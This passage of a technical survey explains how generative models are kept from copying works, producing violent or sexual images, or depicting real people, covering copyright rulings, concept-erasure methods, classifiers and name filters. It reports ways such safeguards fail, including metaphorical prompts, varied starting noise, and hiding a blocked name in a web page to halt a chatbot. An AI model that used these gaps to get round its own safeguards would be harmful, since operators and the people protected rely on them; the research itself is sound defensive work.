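*p*(new) ∝ *p*(safe)^*w* × *p*(risky)^(1 − *w*)

The program chooses the smallest weight *w* that keeps the result within the budget. Suppose the safe model gives the next word of a novel a 10% chance and the risky model gives it 99%. With a budget of 0.2 for that step, the mixture gives the word about a 33% chance. Over 50 such steps, the total budget is again 10, but the chance of producing the exact passage is only about 10⁻²⁴. The program carries unused budget forward to later steps and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized.

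He and colleagues tested the method with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They scored copying with six measures of overlap and found that the method closed as much as 75% of the gap between the risky and safe models, while the text remained nearly as fluent and factual as the risky model's. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a much smaller safe model, generation took only about 1.1 times as long. This is a good result for a method that needs no reference copies, but it does require a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

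Near access-freeness differs from the legal test for infringement, in which a court compares a particular output with a particular work. Even an output that appears once in a million attempts can count as a copy. The safe model may also have been trained on the work, for example if someone posted a copyrighted poem in a collection labelled as openly licensed. The budget can suppress lawful quotations and facts that only the risky model has learned. Because the risky model had access to the work, its developer can't claim independent creation merely because another model might have produced the same words.

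He and colleagues suggest using the same approach wherever a trusted reference model can constrain a more capable one. For copied texts, the reference is easy to specify, because a model that was not trained on a novel is very unlikely to reproduce it. A model trained only on public-domain books could still describe a massacre in detail, so an operator who wanted to suppress gore would need a different reference model.

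### What the law counts as a copy

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright owner generally has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the underlying facts or ideas. Cooper and colleagues explain in their 2025 study that copying a substantial amount of protected expression is enough, even if it is not the whole work.

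Even then, an exception may apply. The main one in US law is fair use, which can cover parody or copying books to build a search index. Courts consider factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, so the same long quotation could be lawful in a review and unlawful in a pirated edition. A program that compares two texts has no information about these factors.

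As with images, an overlap score can be too low or too high. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, none of its output met their definition of copying, but it wrote scenes with the book's characters and much of its plot, including a pale shape moving through the trees. A court would have to decide whether such borrowing takes protected expression, as courts do in lawsuits over fictional characters. Conversely, a copyright notice that appears in thousands of books would count as an exact match, though copying it harms nobody.

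Probability thresholds have a similar limitation. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% because a probability that high is strong scientific evidence that a model memorized a passage. They point out that the law may need a different threshold, since the practical risk is small if a user must send thousands of prompts to get one copy. They also think the developer bears more responsibility when simple prompts produce the copy than when a user works hard to obtain it.

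### Do the weights contain copies?

A model that never outputs a protected work may still store it. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work.

GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. The Regional Court largely upheld its claims for an injunction, information and damages, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges were convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court would not extend the European exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying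 for analysis, to training that results in memorization. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts had produced them.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs, having accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". The judge held that an intangible thing such as a set of weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But according to the legal publisher Chambers, she found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not reproduce Getty's images, so the claim failed.

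The rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed the Munich court recognisable lyrics that the chatbot had produced. The law firm Grünecker points out in *AI and Copyright Law* that Getty apparently did not establish that Stable Diffusion produced near-identical copies of its photographs. The two courts also applied different laws to different claims. Moreover, a model can contain one work and not another. Stable Diffusion reproduced a training photograph of Ann Graham Lotz almost exactly, so a finding about Getty's images does not establish whether the model contains other images it was trained on. Llama 3.1 70B likewise stores *Harry Potter* but very little of *Sandman Slim*.

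Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had also largely won a case against the music generator Suno over six songs. In the London case, the judge allowed Getty to appeal, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Pinsent Masons cautions that the appeal will leave other questions open. The High Court never decided Getty's claims about training and outputs because Getty withdrew them.

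The outcome matters most for models with published weights. If the weights are an unlawful copy, each download may distribute another one. Cooper and colleagues warn that US courts could award large damages or order the developer to destroy the model. An output filter would not solve this, because it leaves the work in the weights. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the Munich court acknowledged that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. The firm suggests filters for the current model, and licences or retraining for later versions.

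## Restricting a category of content

To restrict violence or sexual content, a developer has to start from a written policy, whereas a safeguard against copying can start from the protected work. The developer then has to turn the policy into labelled examples, because most classifiers learn from examples and every safeguard needs them for testing.

### From a policy to labelled examples

A policy divides the subject into classes and describes what each class covers. People or a vision-language model then label each image with its class and whether it breaks the policy. Developers use these labels to train a classifier, clean a training set or assemble a negation set.

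Policies divide harmful content into different classes. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, labelled 7.94 million images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model whose policy has nine classes. The policy separates nudity from other sexual content and has classes for animal cruelty and for disasters. I2P, a widely used set of test prompts, has seven classes, none of them for disasters. A photograph of a flooded town therefore has an obvious class in LlavaGuard's policy but not in I2P.

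A category such as violence needs a more detailed definition before it can be labelled consistently. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) divides violence into blood, weapon attacks, physical combat and dramatic distress, and includes political mockery and hostile caricature under harassment. An operator who adopted these lists unchanged would steer a model away from boxing matches and many newspaper cartoons, so including each entry is a policy decision.

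Context can change the label even when the visible content stays the same. A surgical photograph may contain as much blood as a picture of a massacre, but a policy may allow it because it teaches surgeons. A policy may also permit nudity in a painting and forbid it in a photograph. If annotators record only "unsafe" and not the reason, someone has to label the image again when the policy changes. Song and colleagues avoided this by recording facts about each image first and applying the rule afterwards.

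News exceptions are particularly hard to apply to generated images. A newspaper may print a photograph of a massacre because it documents an event, which a generated image cannot do, however realistic it looks. The operator can still allow the image as an illustration, but only by considering who asked for it and why.

Annotators are likely to disagree most where applying the policy requires judgment, such as deciding whether a pose is suggestive or a caricature is hostile. Kil and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They asked 20 people to sort images into four classes and compared their answers with Qwen3-VL's. The model agreed with people on 93% of the sexual images and 90% of the violent ones, but on only 76% of the shocking images and 70% of the harassment images. Each category had only about 40 images, and the figures don't measure how often people disagreed with each other.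 Still, they suggest that harassment scores are less trustworthy than nudity scores.

### Filtering the training data

With labels in hand, a developer can remove prohibited images before training. Friedrich and colleagues tested how much this helps by training the same model, with 1.2 billion adjustable weights, on datasets that differed in their share of unsafe images. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones:

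| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering the training data reduced unsafe output only for adversarial prompts, and most of the unsafe output remained. With safe prompts, about 1% of images were classified as unsafe regardless of the training data, a rate that Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier error.

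They also describe the rise from 1.2% unsafe training data to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading because nine out of ten test prompts were adversarial, and a test with fewer of them would have produced a much lower percentage of unsafe output.

The share of unsafe images in the dataset affected unsafe output more than their number did. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A developer with a larger dataset therefore has to remove more images to get the same reduction in unsafe output.

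Part of the remaining 16.6% comes from the text encoder, the separate network that turns prompts into embeddings. The encoder learned from different data, so it can associate words with unsafe content that the image model's training set lacks. The filtered model produced 14.7% unsafe images with CLIP as its encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken such associations. The rest may come from unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed, or from the model combining harmless elements into a harmful scene.

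Filtering did not reduce image quality on the three measures used. However, those measures relied on captions of everyday scenes, so a model could become worse at drawing surgery or classical nudes with hardly any effect on its scores.

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their tests on public models released between 2022 and 2026. Newer models generally produced more unsafe images, but the researchers do not know why. Developers used different, often undisclosed, training data and changed much else between models, so the trend alone does not show that developers of newer models filtered less.

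### Refusing prompts and checking outputs

A service can also refuse a prompt before generating anything. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents two prompt detectors, one that compares a prompt's embedding with labelled clusters and one that uses a language model. Their best accuracy was 100% for deciding whether a prompt was inappropriate and 78% for naming its category. A service can refuse an inappropriate prompt without knowing its category, but a safeguard that steers away from a particular category needs to identify it.

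Prompt filters have trouble with indirect wording. Kil and colleagues give the example of "a dark exchange in an alley", which can produce a picture of a drug deal without mentioning drugs. A filter strict enough to refuse that phrase would also refuse many ordinary requests from crime novelists.

Checking the finished image avoids this problem but depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared moderation tools with human ratings of 1,500 generated images. The images that the tools flagged were usually harmful, but the tools missed much of the harmful content (high precision but low recall). They were especially poor at flagging stereotypes and hate speech, probably because these depend on what a picture implies about a group of people rather than on a visible object such as a wound.

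In most test categories, nearly half or more of the images were harmful, so the high precision would drop on an ordinary service, where violations are rare.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Since users of a downloaded model can switch off its filters, a developer who publishes the weights may try to erase the concept from them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, which needs only the concept's name. Training proceeds as follows:

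1. The model partly generates an image from a prompt that names the concept *c*.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, with the prompt and without it.
3. The program calculates a target that points away from the concept:

   target = ε(no prompt) − η × (ε(*c*) − ε(no prompt))

4. The program adjusts the trainable model to reduce the squared difference between its own prediction for *c* and the target.

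Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for some value without the prompt and 0.3 with it. With η = 1, the training target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. After enough training, naming the concept moves the image away from it. Guidance methods take the same negative step during sampling, but ESD trains it into the weights.

The developer also chooses which layers to train. Training only the cross-attention layers ties the erasure closely to the wording of the prompt, which suits an artist's name. To erase nudity or violence, developers usually train the other layers, so that the erasure depends less on particular words.

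Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a substitute, called an anchor. To remove fights, for example, a developer could train the model to predict for "a fight" what the original predicts for "a conversation". Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *UnHype*, use a target that connects the two methods:

target = ε(anchor) − γ × (ε(*c*) − ε(anchor))

With γ = 0, this is the anchor's prediction, as in Concept Ablation. If the anchor is an empty prompt, it becomes ESD's target.

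Closed-form editing needs no training steps. In a cross-attention layer, matrices convert each token's embedding into a key, which influences where in the image the token matters, and a value, which determines what it contributes. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new matrices that give words such as "nudity" the keys and values of neutral text, while changing those of a list of other words as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so a program can solve it directly.

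UCE is quick, but it acts on the listed words and closely related ones. In tests by Kil and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE reduced the rate of full nudity from 33% to 16% on the UnlearnDiff prompts, while ESD reduced it to 9%. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which avoid explicit words, ESD reduced the rate from 64% to 24%, but with UCE it was 65%.

ESD's advantage disappeared when the target was much broader. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained ESD on 20 keywords from seven harmful categories at once. The share of I2P prompts that produced a harmful image fell only from 42.2% to 42.0%. UCE reduced it to 26.7% but did much more damage to ordinary images, with an FID of 77.4 compared with 38.2 for ESD.

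### Why scores vary between categories

Kil and colleagues compared several safeguards on Stable Diffusion 3, with 60 I2P prompts per category. Qwen3-VL classed each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant, which means that the image no longer showed the kind of subject in question. Their score, the safety rate, is

safety rate = (safe + partial) / all images

The table compares SAFREE, which adjusts the prompt's embedding, with their own method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG). All figures are percentages:

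| Category | No safeguard | SAFREE | EBSG | Not relevant with EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 1.7 |
| Violence | 38.4 | 41.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| Shocking content | 28.3 | 36.7 | 85.0 | 5.0 |
| Illegal activity | 33.3 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Hate | 36.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 25.0 |
| Self-harm | 30.0 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Harassment | 33.4 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 36.7 |

SAFREE did little to suppress either sexual content or violence. The unprotected model already scored 88.3 on the sexual prompts, which left SAFREE little to improve and makes it seem far better at suppressing sexual content than violence. It improved only three of the 60 sexual images and two of the violent ones. EBSG improved 23 of the violent images, a real difference even in a test this small.

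The self-harm score is also misleading. EBSG scored only 46.7, even though full violations fell from 47% of images to 5%. Nearly half of its images did not show the intended subject, and the score counts these as failures. An operator who cares only about blocking self-harm would consider this a success.

EBSG uses pairs of harmful and safe descriptions, such as "knife attack" and "handshake", with optional example images. At each sampling step, it checks whether the image is heading towards a harmful category. If so, it uses the model's attention to find the affected regions and steers each one away from the harmful description and towards the safe one. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, generation with EBSG took 5.3 times as long as unprotected generation, compared with 3.3 times for SAFREE.

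The example images helped most with categories that prompts often describe indirectly. Without them, the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 58 to 35 for self-harm and from 67 to 55 for hate, but stayed at 98 for sexual content, where text can identify nudity fairly well.

Models also produce some categories of harmful content more readily than others. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave harmful prompts to five open models with their external filters disabled. People judged 89% of the images from gore prompts to be harmful, compared with 48% for sexually explicit prompts and 35% for self-harm prompts. Most of the harmful images from self-harm prompts showed graphic violence.

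Narrow categories are easier to suppress than broad ones. After Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.4, their test prompts produced a gun 4% of the time, or 10% under one automated attack. Guns are a narrower category than violence because they look much alike, while violence also includes fists, knives and the aftermath of an explosion.

Kil and colleagues' figures also complicate the finding that newer models are less safe. Without safeguards, full violations across the seven categories fell from 63% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 45% with Stable Diffusion 3 and 36% with the 2024 model FLUX.1-dev. Kil and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge than Friedrich and colleagues did, so the direction of the trend may depend on how one asks for harmful content.

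### Conflicts between categories

An operator usually wants to prohibit several categories at once. It is tempting to put them all into one description and steer away from that, but Xiang and colleagues found that this can badly weaken the safeguard. They tested Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers away from a text description, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. These are the percentages of harmful images:

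| What SLD steered away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Steering away from sexual content nearly eliminated it, but steering away from all seven categories left almost half the images harmful. On sexual prompts, steering away from hate alone gave slightly worse results than using no safeguard.

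This happens because the categories require different directions, which can partly cancel. Suppose the direction away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction away from hate is (−0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which reduces the push away from sexual content from 1 to 0.2. SLD's network makes one prediction for the whole list of keywords rather than averaging separate directions. But when Xiang and colleagues compared that prediction with those for the separate categories, they found that little of the sexual direction remained.

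The size of the effect depends on the wording and the model. Steering away from all seven categories with 42 more detailed keywords left 25.8% of the sexual prompts producing harmful output, instead of 48.8%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figure was 18.2% with the combined description and 7.8% with a description of sexual content alone.

Results from Kil and colleagues suggest that combining categories doesn't always make a safeguard worse overall. They ran SLD's strongest setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found full violations in about 22% of images on average, whether it targeted the categories separately or all at once. But combining the categories raised full violations from 5% to 30% for violence and lowered them from 73% to 55% for shocking content.

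Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. At each sampling step, CASG computes a separate direction for each category and steers away only from the one closest to the direction of the user's prompt, measured by cosine similarity. On a set of 3,443 prompts, this reduced SLD's harmful rate from 25.2% to 9.8%, with almost no change in image quality. Asking GPT-4o to choose the category once, before sampling, reduced the rate to 12.3% on that set but did worse than ordinary SLD on another.

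CASG still has to choose one category at a time, which is a limitation when an image is both sexual and violent. EBSG can assign different parts of an image to different categories. Targeting all seven categories at once lowered EBSG's average score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 only slightly, from 73.6 to 73.1, while SAFREE's fell from 54.5 to 41.9.

This conflict may affect a mixed negation set less than a combined description. The Safe Denoiser gives more weight to references that resemble the current noisy image, so pictures of gore should have little influence once the image clearly begins to show nudity. When Kil and colleagues combined the Safe Denoiser with SAFREE, the average fell from 57.6 to 50.0, a smaller drop than with SAFREE alone. Early in sampling, though, many references match the noise about equally well, and their directions could still cancel out.

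### Harmful content that gets through

Even a safeguard for one category can fail when a request is phrased differently. Kil and colleagues tested metaphorical prompts for violence on Stable Diffusion 3. All 100 images were full violations without a safeguard, compared with 99 with SAFREE and 72 with EBSG. EBSG scored only 23 on these prompts, down from 76.7 on the I2P violence prompts.

More specific descriptions can also evade erasure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a model could still draw a "red car" after researchers had erased "car" from it. By the same logic, a developer who erases "violence" can't assume that the model will no longer draw a stabbing.

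An erased concept can return when the same prompt is run with different starting noise. Many tests miss this because they use one fixed starting noise per prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei et al., 2026) tested 200 nudity prompts on altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, first with the fixed noise and then with 20 others. Among the prompts that produced no nudity with the fixed noise, nudity appeared in 7% of the new images from the ESD version, 25% from the UCE version and 31% from the SAFREE version.

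ESD's overall failure rate was 14% of images with the fixed noise and about 13% with the others. A test with one image per prompt can therefore estimate the average well, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe. If every apparently safe prompt had a 7% chance of failure per image, a user who generated 20 images would get at least one failure about 77% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because failures tend to cluster on certain prompts.

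Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to training on random noise, much of which doesn't produce the concept, so the model learns little from it. Their method generates images from 20 starting noises, scores them with a classifier and trains on the four that show the concept most strongly. For ESD, this reduced the figure from 7% to 2%. They used NudeNet during training and a different classifier for the test, so the improvement isn't due only to content that NudeNet misses.

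### Harmless content that disappears

Stronger suppression can damage permitted content that resembles the target. Vice and colleagues show that a model using SafeCLIP, which its developers had edited to avoid violence, removed the knife and the meat from a picture of a chef slicing meat. When asked for a painting of a child on a red floor against a red background, the model drew a dog instead of the child. The researchers suggest that red had become entangled with blood.

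These are individual pictures from researchers who propose a rival method, so they don't show how common the problem is. Vice and colleagues also measured embeddings for harmless phrases related to each category, including figures of speech such as "burning desire". After editing, some of these embeddings moved up to 32% closer to the embedding of an empty prompt, which suggests that the phrases had lost some of their meaning. Friedrich and colleagues found that SafeCLIP lowered unsafe output more than the other encoders they tested, so its safety gain may come with somewhat worse handling of ordinary prompts.

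Erasure can also affect properties that the developer never named. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that erasing "red car" affected red buses. In another case, the researchers erased "couch" and then used a prompt that included a blue couch, and the blue appeared on a potted plant.

Some harmless phrases share only a word with the target. A retention set for nudity should include "nude lipstick" and "naked mole rat", because a safeguard that reacts to words could refuse or distort both. This kind of error seems avoidable. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) erased "Mickey Mouse" with a small add-on and found that "Mickey" disappeared too, while "Mouse" largely survived. The method measures similarity of meaning, not shared words.

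Wójcik and colleagues argue that many erasure methods affect neighbouring concepts because they change the weights in the same way for every prompt. Their system, UnHype, uses a second network to generate a different change for each prompt. The change is large enough to suppress a forbidden concept and should be close to zero for an unrelated one. The second network still has to distinguish between the two, so with a borderline prompt it can suppress harmless content or fail to suppress forbidden content.

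### Why a category safeguard must generalise

A category safeguard has to work on content that nobody listed. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested this with the Eiffel Tower. Erasing five descriptions, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", made the model draw the tower less often even when a prompt named it. Erasing the name also affected the images produced from the descriptions. An operator restricting a category such as violence wants this effect, because users can describe a violent scene in more ways than anyone could list.

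For an item safeguard, the same spread would be harmful. In another experiment from the same work, erasing van Gogh's *Starry Night* had little effect on his style or on other artworks that the model had memorized. That would resolve a complaint about one painting, but not help an operator who wanted to suppress van Gogh's style as a whole. Erasing many artworks was less precise and distorted unrelated ones.

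The difference affects how an operator should set up a negation set. Suppose a model reproduces a published photograph of a massacre. If the photographer complains, the safeguard should block that photograph but allow other battle scenes, so each reference should suppress only a narrow range of images. If the operator forbids gore, those other scenes are also violations, so the same photograph, used as a reference, has to suppress a much wider range.

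## Keeping a model from depicting a particular person

A safeguard for the actor has to stop the model from depicting her in any pose, costume or setting, but still let it depict everyone else, including people who look like her or share her name. Whether changing the model can do this depends on where the model gets her face from.

### Two routes to a likeness

If many training pictures carry a person's name in their captions, the model learns to associate the name with the face, and anyone can get a new picture of that person by typing the name. Otherwise, a user has to supply the person's likeness. Many image and video generators accept a photograph along with the prompt. A separate network turns the photograph into embeddings that preserve details of the face, and the generator uses them much as it uses the words in the prompt. People who run a model on their own computers can also fine-tune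 it on a dozen or so photographs of the person and save the result as a small add-on. Voice cloning works similarly. A program computes a speaker embedding from a short recording, and a speech model uses it to read any text aloud in that voice.

In symbols, the two routes draw a picture *y* from different distributions:

*p*(*y* | name) and *p*(*y* | description, photograph)

Erasing the actor's name from the weights changes the images the model generates from the name, but barely changes those it generates from a photograph of the actor. The photograph provides the face, so the prompt can be "a woman on a beach", without a name. To prevent this by changing the weights, a developer would have to make the model worse at copying any face from a photograph, including the user's own.

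Most private people face only the second risk. If a teacher has a few holiday pictures online, a model asked for her by name will probably draw a stranger, but a pupil can use her profile picture to put her in any scene. One defence is cloaking, which *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as adding small disturbances to a photograph before posting it, so that it looks normal to people but is hard for models to learn from. Cloaking does not protect pictures that are already online.

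Safeguards against copying don't close the first route either. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, in *Beyond Memorization*, show this for a model that never reproduces a training image. Suppose a share α of the training images recognisably show Tom Cruise, and the model's outputs differ from the training data by at most δ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images. Then the chance that at least one of *N* independent outputs shows him is at least

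1 − (1 − α + δ)^*N*

With α = 0.001, δ = 0.0005 and 10,000 outputs, this is about 99%. The bound is useful only if α is larger than δ. If someone appears in three pictures out of a billion, no real model is likely to match its training data closely enough to meet that condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For a film star, it confirms that a model prevented from copying images can still produce the person's likeness.

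Their remedy is to keep the model from learning the face in the first place. A language model splits each caption into a permitted part, such as the room, and a forbidden part, such as the person in it. Let *g* be the training gradient for the permitted caption and *f* the gradient for the forbidden one. The program trains with

*g*(new) = *g* − [(*g* · *f*) / ‖*f*‖²] × *f*

If *g* is (3, 4) and *f* is (0, 2), the new gradient is (3, 0), which has no component in the forbidden direction. The proof covers only the immediate effect of very small steps. The developer also has to know whom to protect before training begins.

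### How MACE erases a name

For a model that already knows many famous people, the usual reference is MACE, short for Mass Concept Erasure. Lu and colleagues designed it to remove up to 100 names at once, in four steps:

1. The text encoder mixes information between words, so in "Bill Clinton walking", the embedding of "walking" also contains some information about Clinton. MACE edits the cross-attention matrices so that the surrounding words behave as they would if the prompt said "a person walking".
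2. For each name, it generates eight pictures and uses a segmentation program to outline the person.
3. It trains a small add-on for each name that reduces the attention which the outlined area gives to the name.
4. It merges the 100 add-ons into a single set of weights, by solving a least-squares problem that keeps each add-on's effect on its own name and keeps other text unchanged.

To test the result, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew so well that the GIPHY detector recognised more than 99% of the portraits. They erased 100 and kept the other 100 as a retention set. Let *E* be the share of pictures of erased people that the detector still identifies, and *R* the share for retained people. The overall score is the harmonic mean of successful erasure and successful retention:

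*H* = 2 / [1 / (1 − *E*) + 1 / *R*]

An ordinary average would give a misleadingly high score to a model that forgets everyone. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which a version of ESD brought *E* down to 0%, but *R* was only 0.5%. The ordinary average of 100% (100% minus *E*) and 0.5% is about 50%, while the harmonic mean is about 1%.

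Lu and colleagues also measured what each part of MACE contributes. All figures are percentages:

| Version | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5 | 93.9 | 6.8 |
| Surrounding words edited | 67.8 | 85.1 | 46.7 |
| Add-ons included, combined by a weighted sum | 0.1 | 32.2 | 48.7 |
| Add-ons merged by least squares | 18.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
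| Full method, trained mainly on later steps | 4.3 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

The weighted sum erased the targets almost perfectly, but it also erased about two thirds of the people it was supposed to keep. One reason is that some of them share a first name with a target. Bill Clinton was on the erasure list and Bill Murray on the retention list, so a method that weakens the word "Bill" damages both. Lu and colleagues show pictures in which MACE removes Clinton and preserves Murray.

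The test counts a picture as a success whenever the detector's first guess is someone other than the target, so a prompt for Clinton could produce another real man and still pass. The 200 people were also chosen because the model draws them very well, so the results don't apply to anyone whose face a user has to supply.

### When a face becomes a particular face

The last row of the table depends on a claim about when a portrait takes on a particular person's features. Lu and colleagues explain that portraits of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley start as much the same vague outline, which could become almost anyone. The details of one man appear after a turning point. Training that changes the model's early predictions for Paul Walker can therefore damage its portraits of other people called Paul.

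MACE avoids this by training mostly at noise levels 200 to 400 out of 1,000. In a run of 50 evenly spaced steps, those levels correspond to about steps 31 to 40. When Lu and colleagues instead trained equally on all noise levels, recognition of the retained people fell from 84.6% to 61.8%.

This is a problem for safeguards that act only early in sampling. In the nudity tests, the Safe Denoiser guided roughly the first 11 of 50 steps, when the predicted image still fits many faces. Pushing the image away from photographs of the actor at that stage could change the pose or hair, and might steer it away from other women too, but her features could still form after the guidance stops. Suppressing a person probably requires guidance later in sampling than suppressing nudity does, which may reduce image quality somewhat.

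The evidence for this is indirect, because MACE changes the weights while the Safe Denoiser changes the sampling steps. Training on all noise levels also made erasure less effective, so part of the difference may come from less efficient training. Lu and colleagues report that focusing training on later steps helps only slightly when there are few names to erase or the names share no words. A memorized portrait is an exception to the general pattern, since its prompt can lead to one face from the first step. A more direct test would guide sampling away from a person's photographs during different ranges of steps and measure how recognizable the person is after each.

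### Erasure results in 2026

Researchers still use the 100-celebrity test. Wójcik and colleagues report these percentages for UnHype and four earlier methods:

| Method | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.4 | 33.3 | 46.9 |
| RECE | 24.0 | 37.9 | 50.5 |
| MACE | 3.5 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| TRCE | 5.1 | 85.3 | 89.9 |
| UnHype | 0.5 | 86.4 | 92.5 |

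After UnHype, the detector recognises almost none of the pictures of erased celebrities. UnHype erases all 100 celebrities in one training run, whereas MACE trains an add-on for each. The gain in retaining other celebrities is smaller. The detector fails to recognise about one in seven pictures of them, though it would miss some pictures from an unaltered model too.

UnHype responds only to the text of the prompt. If a user supplied a photograph of Clinton's daughter with the prompt "a woman on a beach", UnHype should change almost nothing, because the prompt contains no forbidden name. The less such a method affects ordinary prompts, the less it can do about a likeness supplied in a photograph.

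Tu and colleagues show that erasing more celebrities from Stable Diffusion also makes it visibly worse at drawing an unnamed "person". To prevent this, they restrict which parts of an embedding an add-on can respond to. Suppose the embedding of "person" is (1, 0) and that of a celebrity's name is (0.8, 0.6). If the add-on receives only the second number, its input is 0 for "person" and 0.6 for the name, so it can alter the celebrity without affecting the general concept of a person.

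They tested this by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and pornographic content together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector recognised 7.5% of the pictures of erased celebrities and 83.4% of those of retained ones, compared with 6.3% and 78.5% for MACE. NudeNet found 121 exposed body parts, compared with 158 for MACE. A single altered model can therefore suppress both named people and a content category, but it is unclear how far this scales. Lu and colleagues found that MACE's harmonic mean fell as the list of erased names grew from 10 to 100, and they warn that thousands could be a problem. Anyone who downloads the altered model can also fine-tune it on new photographs of an erased celebrity.

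### Blocking a name in text

A language model depicts people mainly by writing about them, and the simplest safeguard is to stop it from writing a person's name. A filter checks the output against a list of names as the model generates it, and ends the answer if a listed name appears.

A well-known example of the drawbacks came in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon removed the block. Several other names still stopped the chatbot, including that of Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal when he was an Australian mayor.

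Many people are called David Mayer, including a Rothschild heir and a theatre historian. Suppose a filter blocks the name to protect one of them, and 50 of every 1,000 requests about a David Mayer concern him. The filter stops all 1,000, so 95% of the answers it blocks are about other people. Adding names to the list makes this worse, because each one also blocks answers about everyone else who shares it.

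A name filter works poorly even for the man it is meant to protect. It blocks a true account of his career as well as a false claim that he was convicted of a crime, but it misses the false claim if the model calls him "the former mayor" of his town. Strangers could also disrupt the service by hiding a blocked name in a web page, because a chatbot that repeated the name while summarising the page would stop.

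A better filter would use the context, such as a profession or a place, to work out which David Mayer the answer is about, and then check the claim itself. This takes more computation and will sometimes pick the wrong man. It also wouldn't stop a user who pastes in a colleague's emails and asks for a new one in the same style, because the user can leave out the name and add it later.

### A register of faces

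Since a user can supply anyone's photograph, some services start from the person who wants protection and search for her likeness. The largest example is YouTube's likeness detection, which looks for altered or AI-generated videos of people who have enrolled. According to YouTube, it works as follows:

1. A person over 18 signs up and consents to a biometric search.
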